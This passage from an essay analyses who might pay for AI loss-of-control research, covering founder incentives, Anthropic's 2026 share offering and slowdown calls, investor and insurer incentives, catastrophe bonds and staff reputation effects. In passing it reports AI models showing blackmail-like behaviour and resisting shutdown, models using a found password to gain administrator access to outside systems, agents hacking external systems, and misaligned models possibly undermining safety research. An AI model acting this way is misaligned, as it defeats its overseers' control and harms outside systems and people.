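Anthropic is a useful test because its founders have considerable control and its chief executive has published a high estimate of the risk. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, *Form S-1* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

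Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares. That is about 1.4% of the company, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, which values the whole company at about $1.4 trillion. In the spending model, a co-founder who valued survival at $20 billion would have Anthropic spend about $35 billion on the slow research if Anthropic created the whole 5% risk. If Anthropic created only a third of that risk, the co-founder would have it spend nothing. Seven co-founders voting together would make the same choice, because they have seven times as much to lose but also bear seven times as much of the cost.

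The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who expects to keep only a fifth of a holding personally loses a fifth as much when the company spends on research, and so may approve much more spending. This effect disappears if the founder cares as much about what the donations would achieve as about personal wealth.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global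 agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Altman acknowledged that safety measures have significant costs but said pacing would be well worth them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that market forces were already sufficient.

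According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the founder's argument most directly when he said that every developer already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking others to go first. The delay is evidence that a founder will give up some sales for safety. But companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to fix an unsafe or insecure product before releasing it, so we can infer little from the delay about whether Meta would pay for research on systems that conceal their aims.

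Anthropic's actions over the next two months were mixed. According to Mowshowitz, the company indicated in its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. In early November, one group estimated that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

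On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly developers could use AI to improve AI, and slow the advance of the most capable models more generally. This time Anthropic took some costly steps alone, delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

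Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

### Why a founder might prefer a common rule

A purely selfish founder who would refuse to slow down alone could still have good reason to ask for such a law. In the earlier example, total risk is 12% and the founder's company contributes two percentage points of it. Suppose that slowing down halves a company's contribution. If only the founder's company slows down, the risk falls to 11%, which is worth $0.2 billion to the founder. But customers move to faster rivals, and the founder loses perhaps a quarter of a $20 billion holding, or $5 billion.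 If every company slows down, the risk falls to 6%, which is worth $1.2 billion to the founder. No rival gains an advantage, so the founder may lose only 5% of the holding, or $1 billion, which is less than the gain.

The same applies to research. Suppose three $1 trillion companies each contribute a third of the 5% risk, and each has a founder who values survival at $20 billion. None of them would buy any of the slow research alone, but together they would buy $110 billion of it and reduce the risk to 1.7%. Self-preservation could therefore fund a lot of research, but only if the founders can bind one another to pay.

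Even if a common rule made every developer stop and removed the whole 12% risk, the benefit to the founder would be only $2.4 billion. A founder who would lose $10 billion by stopping would oppose that rule unless they valued survival at more than $83 billion.

A call for common rules may also have little to do with fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader could gain from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. This suspicion is reasonable, but Altman and Musk run competing companies and would have had reason to object if the proposal served only Anthropic. The rules might still protect all the large developers from newcomers. Founders also give up little by supporting the rules if Congress is unlikely to pass them.

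Anthropic's own delay is better evidence of its founders' motives than the call for legislation, because the delay holds whether or not other companies follow. But it may not have cost the founders much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, which made each co-founder more than $1 billion richer on paper. Moving staff also costs them little. If 100 researchers cost the company $200 million a year, including their computing, a co-founder with 1.4% of the shares bears less than $3 million of that. These steps are consistent with founders being willing to pay for research and accept a short delay, but they don't show whether any founder would give up the lead.

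## Whether investors and insurers will demand the work

Anthropic's co-founders own only about a tenth of the company, so other investors bear most of the cost of research and delays. Developers depend on investors for capital and on insurers for protection against claims. If either group insisted on loss-of-control research, a developer would have a commercial reason to pay for it.

### What a shareholder can lose

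Under limited liability, a court can take a company's assets to pay damages, but not its shareholders' houses and savings. Someone who invests $10,000 in an AI developer can therefore lose at most $10,000, whether its product fails or its AI system causes a disaster costing trillions.

This protection lets ordinary people invest in large companies, but it also makes some terrible gambles attractive to shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could release a system early, with a 99% chance of adding $200 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $100 trillion of harm to other people. On average, the shareholders gain $188 billion and everyone else loses $1 trillion. A shareholder who keeps 1% of their savings in the company risks only that 1%.

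The example works because the shareholder's other savings survive. Human extinction would kill the shareholder and destroy those savings, so investors have the same personal reason as founders to fear it. But most investors can't direct the research budget as a founder can; they can only buy or sell shares.

### Why share prices carry little signal

Buying and selling could still influence developers if investors paid less for the shares of dangerous ones. A standard formula values a share at

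*D* / (*r* − *g*),

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the rate at which the dividend grows. With a dividend of 1, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 1/0.04, or 25.

Adding a 1% chance each year that the world ends and dividends stop has roughly the same effect as raising the required return by one percentage point. The share is then worth 1/0.05, or 20. Every other share with the same prospects also falls to 20, whether or not the company makes AI. Selling shares in a reckless developer to buy shares in a careful one doesn't protect an investor, because both would become worthless in the same event.

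The reckless developer may even be worth more than its careful rival, although it creates all of the danger. If cutting corners raises its growth to 4.5%, its shares are worth about 22, compared with 20 for the rival's.

Prices encourage prevention much better when a failure would ruin only the company that causes it. If the 1% risk were of one developer going bankrupt, only its shares would fall to 20, and investors would reward it for fixing the problem. Shareholders therefore have good reason to care about an agent that might destroy customers' records.

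The general level of share prices is a poor measure of the risk either way. A price of 20 could also mean that investors require a 9% return, or expect 3% growth. If they expect AI to raise growth to 5% and also to bring a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the price stays at 25. Investors who think the risk is higher than others do can bet on a fall in prices, but they profit only if fear spreads before the disaster, because nobody can collect on the disaster itself.

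### The owner of the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company, which gives them a different incentive. They can't avoid the risk by selling their shares in one developer, but they gain if anyone reduces it. Halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would raise the value of the share in the example from 20 to 22.2, and that of the whole portfolio by about 11%. A fund with $1 trillion would gain $111 billion. It has a selfish reason to want research that benefits all developers, even if the developer that pays for it earns nothing extra.

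The same applies to less extreme disasters. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). An investor who owned stock in every developer would want them to share safety methods that each might prefer to keep from its rivals.

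But each fund would prefer that others pay. Suppose halving the risk costs $200 billion in research and lost sales. The owners of $100 trillion of shares would together gain $11 trillion, 55 times the cost. A $1 trillion fund that paid the whole cost would lose $89 billion, while a fund that paid nothing would still gain 11%.

Free-riding is a weaker explanation for why funds don't apply cheap forms of pressure, such as letters, meetings and votes. A $5 million campaign would benefit a $1 trillion fund's savers on average if it had even a 1 in 22,000 chance of halving the risk. The fund's manager would gain much less. A fee of 0.05% a year brings in $500 million, and the 11% rise in the fund's value would add about $56 million a year. The campaign would need roughly a 1 in 110 chance of success to recover its cost in fees over ten years. A competitor that tracks the same index would get the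 same rise without spending anything, and could charge savers slightly less.

These calculations also assume that the manager believes the yearly risk is 1%. A manager who thinks it is one in a million has almost nothing to gain, however much of the market the fund owns.

The fund's gain also depends on which measure it asks for. If a measure halves the risk but permanently lowers growth from 4% to 3.5%, the share is still worth 20 and the fund gains nothing. A diversified owner should therefore be more willing to support research and monitoring than a long slowdown that delays the economic benefits of AI.

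### What funds have asked for

Investors have questioned large technology companies about AI, but mostly about harms other than loss of control. At Alphabet's annual meeting in 2025, for example, shareholders proposed reports on how the company obtains data for AI and on how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Neither proposal passed. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes, and Anthropic's founders do on most matters, so even a determined group of funds can usually only try to persuade them.

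SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, made a more direct demand in September 2026, when it asked Anthropic to postpone its share offering because of safety concerns, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It then made the same request to the banks selling the shares, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. On 10 November, it wrote to prospective investors to urge caution. Anthropic listed its shares nine days later.

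The timing made sense, because investors have the most influence over a company before they invest. But Anthropic did not need the money urgently. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion, so a few funds refusing to invest could hardly have changed its plans.

Investors have occasionally backed a developer partly because they cared about the danger. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds research on extinction risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. An investor who would accept a lower return for more safety is partly making a gift. Such money is now a very small part of the total. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering and $26 billion in a separate private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).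 The round Tallinn led was about a thousandth of those two sums combined.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October prospectus gives investors ample warning of the risks. Its risk section has 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Meta's risk section had 15,600 words when the company went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

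Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems could cause large-scale harm without human intervention. It described behaviour resembling blackmail in its own and other companies' models, including attempts to resist shutdown. Mills reports that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks.

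According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that its models do a growing share of its safety research and that misaligned models could undermine that work. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to improve safety by spending more, because part of the money would fund work done by models that may be misaligned.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and, to look like a normal company, understates how much it would pay for safety. The length of the risk section is poor evidence against this, since the section also covers computing contracts, lawsuits and regulation.

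Chakravorti objects instead that Anthropic describes harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic, which is what the law on prospectuses requires. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms that fall on everyone else. That could help legislators and courts, and some of those harms might eventually cost shareholders money through legal claims. But the statement alone would not give shareholders a reason to spend money on harms that never lead to claims.

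### What the prospectus commits the company to

Anthropic says that a team examines each new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). A board committee helps oversee safety and security. Under a separate company policy, the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make the risk unavoidable.

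These constraints govern decisions about models but do not set a research budget. A company could follow every step and still spend very little on methods for restraining a system that conceals its aims.

Outside shareholders also have limited power to enforce the arrangements. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep them throughout the case. If votes were proportional to value, 10% would be around $150 billion of shares. A coalition of the largest funds might reach that threshold, but each member would have the free-riding problem described above. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement separately.

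Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, so a delay that lost a fifth of a quarter's revenue would cost about $3.4 billion. With $131 billion in hand, it could easily afford that. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

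### How investors responded

Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but investors bought 980 million at $83, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had reached seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

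The sceptics Krudy quotes objected to the price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, thought the valuation was too high given uncertainty about competition and market size. The investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, since shares are often cheaper some time after a company lists. Neither objection would lead a developer to do more safety research.

The warnings did not deter buyers, but this doesn't show that investors ignored them. As the formula shows, they might have accepted a real risk of catastrophe and still paid $83 because they expected rapid growth or their other investments carried the same risk.

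Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that are bad for profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. The shares rose after Anthropic announced its six-week delay, but that may be because investors liked the prospect of limits on its rivals. A six-month delay to an Anthropic model while OpenAI carried on would be a stronger test of Tallarita's prediction.

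Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business pressure. If he keeps that promise, it will be because he and the other founders control the company, not because shareholders asked for it.

### Disclosing a risk and being paid to reduce it

A company that discloses a risk warns investors that they could lose money, which makes it harder for them to sue later on the grounds that they weren't warned. The company does not have to do anything about the risk. Disclosure can lead to safety spending only if investors then pay more for a company that reduces the risk, and they can do that only if they can tell that the risk has been reduced.

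Lenders could reward loss-of-control research directly through the terms of a loan. Some companies already issue bonds whose interest rate depends on whether they meet an environmental target. An AI developer could similarly borrow $10 billion at a rate that falls by a quarter of a percentage point if independent testers find that its monitoring catches 95% of planted sabotage. Passing would save the developer $25 million a year, so it could spend up to that much each year on better monitoring without losing money.

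Lenders would offer such terms only if good monitoring made them more likely to be repaid, or if they were willing to subsidise it. Like a share price, the interest rate could reflect failures that might bankrupt one developer. It would be much less useful for extinction, because lenders would not survive to be repaid, whatever rate they had charged. The bond would also reward the developer for passing the test, which might be easier than making its systems safer. Buyers of Anthropic's shares had no such terms and paid $83 regardless of what the company later spent on research.

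### How insurance could create a buyer

An insurer has a more direct reason than a shareholder to want fewer disasters, because it pays the claims. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected claim is $100 million a year, so the premium has to be higher than that. If better monitoring halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by about $50 million, and the developer could profitably pay up to that amount for the monitoring. The insurer might instead make monitoring a condition of cover, or pay for the research itself and keep the savings.

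Demand from insurers would overcome much of the problem with customers, because an insurer can study many companies' failures without waiting to suffer one itself. It would also make the work easier to check in advance, since an insurer that expects to lose billions can afford to employ specialists.

A developer worth $1 trillion has little reason to buy $5 trillion of insurance, since the last $4 trillion would protect only its victims. Developers would therefore buy too little cover for the largest disasters unless a law required more, even if insurers were eager to sell it.

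### Why insurers hold back

Insurers price car insurance using records of millions of past accidents, but they have no such record for loss of control. If one specialist puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, the expected yearly cost is either $10 million or $500 million. A cautious insurer will charge close to the higher figure, and a developer that believes the lower one will refuse to pay it. Without a record of past losses, neither can say how much a new safety method should lower the premium.

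The losses might also arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to firms that use AI agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than about 120, so $120 million is usually enough to pay them. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw makes them fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must keep $10 billion available. If investors want an 8% return on that capital, holding it costs $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

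Insurers don't have enough capital to cover the worst disasters. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held between $700 billion and $800 billion in capital in 2025. That would cover a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina several times over, but only about a twentieth of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers may also lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

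Anthropic has had trouble insuring much more ordinary risks. Its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and it has promised to compensate other parties for certain losses without a cap. If insurers are reluctant to cover copyright claims, which courts have handled for centuries, they are unlikely to offer cover for loss of control.

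Some insurers have begun to remove AI from their existing policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had already asked regulators for permission to use exclusions of their own, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its.

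This retreat could increase the pressure on developers in one way. A firm whose insurer no longer covers its AI agents has to bear the losses itself or get the developer to promise to pay them. An unlimited promise makes the developer, which is best able to prevent ordinary failures, pay for them. But the developer still can't pay more than it has, so the promise adds little pressure to prevent the largest disasters.

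Not all insurers have withdrawn. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from underperforming AI tools. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance for years. These policies create demand for testing and monitoring, but mainly for faults that occur often enough for an insurer to measure. Customers already pay to avoid those faults.

Liability law could matter more to this market than developers' caution. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggested that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers. A delay may lower the chance of an accident, but nobody can measure by how much, whereas liability rules determine whether an accident leads to a claim.

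### When insurers act as regulators

Even an insurer that covers a risk may do little to reduce it. The insurer can raise the premium without requiring the client to change its behaviour, and a client with cover has less to fear from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, examines when insurance makes companies more careful overall.

Trout finds that insurers have the most potential to improve safety where companies would otherwise be careless because they could not pay for the harm, competition pushes them to hurry, or their managers underestimate rare disasters. Leading AI developers fit this description well. Whether insurers improve safety in practice depends on the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market. An insurer that can observe its clients' precautions and expects to keep those clients for years has reason to invest in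 safety. An insurer that competes for clients every year may lose them if it imposes strict conditions, and its rivals can copy any research it pays for.

Trout concludes that the market needs help from the law. One option is compulsory insurance that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurance company that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear its own losses. Insurers might then demand a good deal of loss-of-control research, but only because the law required developers to buy insurance.

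### Who could cover the largest losses

Three arrangements could extend cover beyond what ordinary insurers offer. They differ mainly in who provides the money and what triggers payment.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the damage | What triggers payment | Does it deal with extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | A valid claim against the developer | No |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers, with help from developers' fees | A loss too large for private cover | Only through fees charged in advance |
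| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the amount they put in | An event defined in the contract | No |
| Mutual insurer | All the member developers | A valid claim against one member | No |

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed a government indemnity that would cover catastrophic losses and require developers to pay a fee based on the risk they create. Because developers pay before anything happens, the fee can reflect the risk of extinction, even though nobody would be left to receive compensation. A developer that reduced its risk would pay less, so it would have a reason to buy research into preventing even a disaster for which no court could punish it.

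The fee would be hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Honest experts may still be wrong, and the fee depends heavily on their estimates. For the $3,400 trillion harm in the spending model, a yearly risk of one in a million would cost a developer $3.4 billion a year, which the largest could pay. A risk of one in 10,000 would cost $340 billion, several times Anthropic's annual revenue, and a 5% risk would cost $170 trillion. At risks close to those some founders have mentioned, a full fee would amount to a ban. A government that wanted the industry to continue would have to charge less, and developers would then again ignore part of the harm.

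Trout would use some of the fees to fund safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers each give $1 million, the project receives $9 million, of which $6 million is public money. If one developer gives $3 million alone, it receives only that $3 million. This rewards developers for supporting work that helps them all, which each would rather leave to the others. But developers would still choose the projects, and they might avoid research that could show their systems are too dangerous to release.

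A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before any disaster, to compensate victims if one occurs. A developer might sell $500 million of bonds and place the money in a trust. If a defined event occurs within three years, such as its agents causing more than $1 billion of damage to outside computer systems, the trust pays the victims. Otherwise, the investors get their money back at the end of the three years. They receive a high rate of interest until the event occurs or the term ends. If they charged 6% a year for taking the risk, the developer would pay $30 million a year for it. Evidence that its systems were safer could lower that rate, so the developer would have a reason to produce it.

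Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, where scientists can quickly measure wind speed or ground movement. It would be harder to agree on whether an AI system had acted against its operators' intentions, especially if the operators controlled the records. Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms have little to do with the stock market, whereas an AI disaster could lower AI share prices on the same day. The market for all catastrophe bonds was worth somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025, so it could cover less than half the cost of another Hurricane Katrina. Investors also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they couldn't use their money afterwards even if the trust returned it.

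A mutual insurer would let developers cover one another. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, which makes about $16 billion available. Like Friedman's proposal for shared liability, an AI mutual would give developers reasons to care about each other's safety, but its members would agree on premiums and safety conditions beforehand.

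The nuclear arrangement spreads a loss over more than 90 reactors. A mutual insurer for AI would have only a handful of leading developers to share a loss, and a flaw in a common training method might affect all of them at once. The insurer could employ independent inspectors so that rivals would not have to show each other their models, but its members would have to be willing to expel a company that failed an inspection.

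Suppose six developers each pledged $20 billion, giving the mutual $120 billion, nearly enough to cover the damage from another Hurricane Katrina. If the mutual had a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all, its expected loss would be $1.2 billion a year, and research that halved the risk would save it $600 million a year. If that research cost $1.4 billion, as the most effective research in the spending model does, the mutual would recover the money in a little over two years. With the slow research, which costs $69 billion to halve the risk, recovering the money would take 115 years.

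## Whether reputation with recruits and governments pays for the work

Shareholders and insurers would pay for research that lowers their own losses. Researchers choosing an employer and officials deciding which companies to trust might instead reward it because it helps them judge what kind of company they are dealing with. A developer could then fund loss-of-control research to impress them, even if it expected to gain nothing from the results.

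### How a costly signal works

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains this kind of spending. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but they can see how much education each has. In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. An amount of education *y* costs a less able worker *y* but an able worker only *y*/2, because able people find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least an amount *m* of education, and 1 to everyone else.

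A less able worker who reaches the minimum is left with 2 − *m*, so studying leaves him worse off if *m* is above 1. An able worker is left with 2 − *m*/2 and gains from studying as long as *m* is below 2. Any minimum between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the able workers to study. Education is then a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would lose more than they gain by doing it.

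Education in this example teaches nobody anything useful. Able workers stop studying at the minimum because further education doesn't raise their pay. Employers learn as much from a minimum of 1.1 as from one of 1.9, although able workers need far more education to meet the higher one.

A developer can't easily show how seriously it takes the risk of losing control. In the earlier spending model, a developer worth $1 trillion that accepts a 5% risk gets back only 50 cents for the first dollar it spends on the slow research, so it buys none. A rival that considers the risk negligible gets back nothing. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to either company. The careless one would spend up to $1 billion to get it, and the careful one up to about $2 billion. If recruits and officials expect $1.5 billion of research, only the careful company will pay for it, and it would not have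 funded the slow research otherwise.

Spending $1.5 billion, a small sum compared with the danger, lowers the risk from 5% to about 4.9%, and the developer then stops because its audience is satisfied. The developer's budget depends on what its audience expects and what the reputation is worth, so a larger danger increases spending only if the audience notices it and asks for more. An audience that settles for $500 million of research gets it from both companies, so it can't tell which one is careful.

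Recruits and officials also give credit only for work they can see and trace to a company. A named team, a published paper or a large pledge earns a company more credit than a year spent checking other people's results. A company seeking a better reputation therefore has more reason to fund work that is clearly its own than work whose benefits are spread across the field. It may still invest in its reputation for years before it benefits.

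### What a good name is worth in hiring

A developer that pays 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each would save $100 million a year if a reputation for safety let it pay them 10% less. That would fund 50 safety researchers at $2 million each, including computing. It is harder to establish whether researchers accept less money for this reason.

The AI industry's most expensive departures had much to do with safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have presented it as the more careful of the two. Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August and said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but he stayed only about six months.

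The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. When Meta offered very large pay packages that summer, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said they had tempted fewer of his colleagues because people there cared about the company's mission.

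This evidence suggests that reputation matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of a reputation for safety from other influences. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its employees had reason to expect their shares to rise, and SignalFire gave some of the credit to researchers' autonomy and flexible working. Mann had an obvious interest in his explanation being accepted. Google DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its staff without presenting itself as the careful alternative. Data on which job candidates chose when two developers offered them similar jobs at different pay would be much more informative, but developers don't publish it.

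### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The announcement also asked machine learning researchers to join.

The promise was a weak signal because a careless company could have made it too. Announcing it required almost no spending, and the expense would come later, when the team asked for chips that other teams wanted. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it holds today is only 2.5% of what it will hold in three years.

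Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". That month, people familiar with the team told Fortune it had never received anything close to the promised share.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The strong model often did better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. The promise helped to fund useful research for a time, but it couldn't guarantee that the research would continue once it competed with products for chips.

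### The staff who spoke up in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that he said researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

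Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's lack of a plan came in the same exchange. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

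A company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to write this weeks before it sold shares, so Hubinger's candour is better evidence of sincerity than most safety announcements. Admitting that the company doesn't know how to control what it is building would also be an unlikely way to promote its products. Sceptics still suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon felt he had to deny that his posts were a "marketing stunt".

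Coxon's decision to leave the industry altogether matters more for the economics. A developer gains from a good reputation only if worried researchers prefer it to its rivals, and a researcher who thinks all developers are reckless gives none of them that advantage.

Worried researchers also work for every large developer, rather than gathering at one especially careful company. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that automated AI research will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the total later reached 1,171. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI both signed.

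The signers asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers for anything or threaten to leave, and several of them, including Amodei, were employers themselves. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. The statement shows that many of the people developers most need are worried, but it gave no developer a commercial reason to change its budget.

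### Whether staff can enforce a promise

Employees have a great advantage over outsiders because they can see whether the chips arrive. They can also do real damage by leaving together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. This is the clearest case of AI staff forcing a developer to act, and they used their power to restore a chief executive. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact.

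A walkout over a safety budget is much harder to organise. If keeping a promise costs a developer $1 billion and replacing a senior researcher costs $10 million, breaking the promise saves money unless at least 100 senior researchers resign. Staff also have a reason to let others resign for them, since only those who leave give up pay and shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing employees could also lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although those shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat.

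While working at Google DeepMind, Alex Turner opposed a Pentagon contract that he said had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, which Hassabis passed to two senior policy executives. Turner told the New York City Council in October that the executives never finished evaluating the proposal and that Google signed while they waited, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. He left in June. The dispute was about military use of AI, not loss of control, but it shows how little one respected employee may achieve alone.

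Companies can also ignore staff warnings that are directly about loss of control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Resignations may even make it easier for a company to break its next promise. If the most worried researchers leave first, those who remain are less likely to object, and the company can satisfy them with less.

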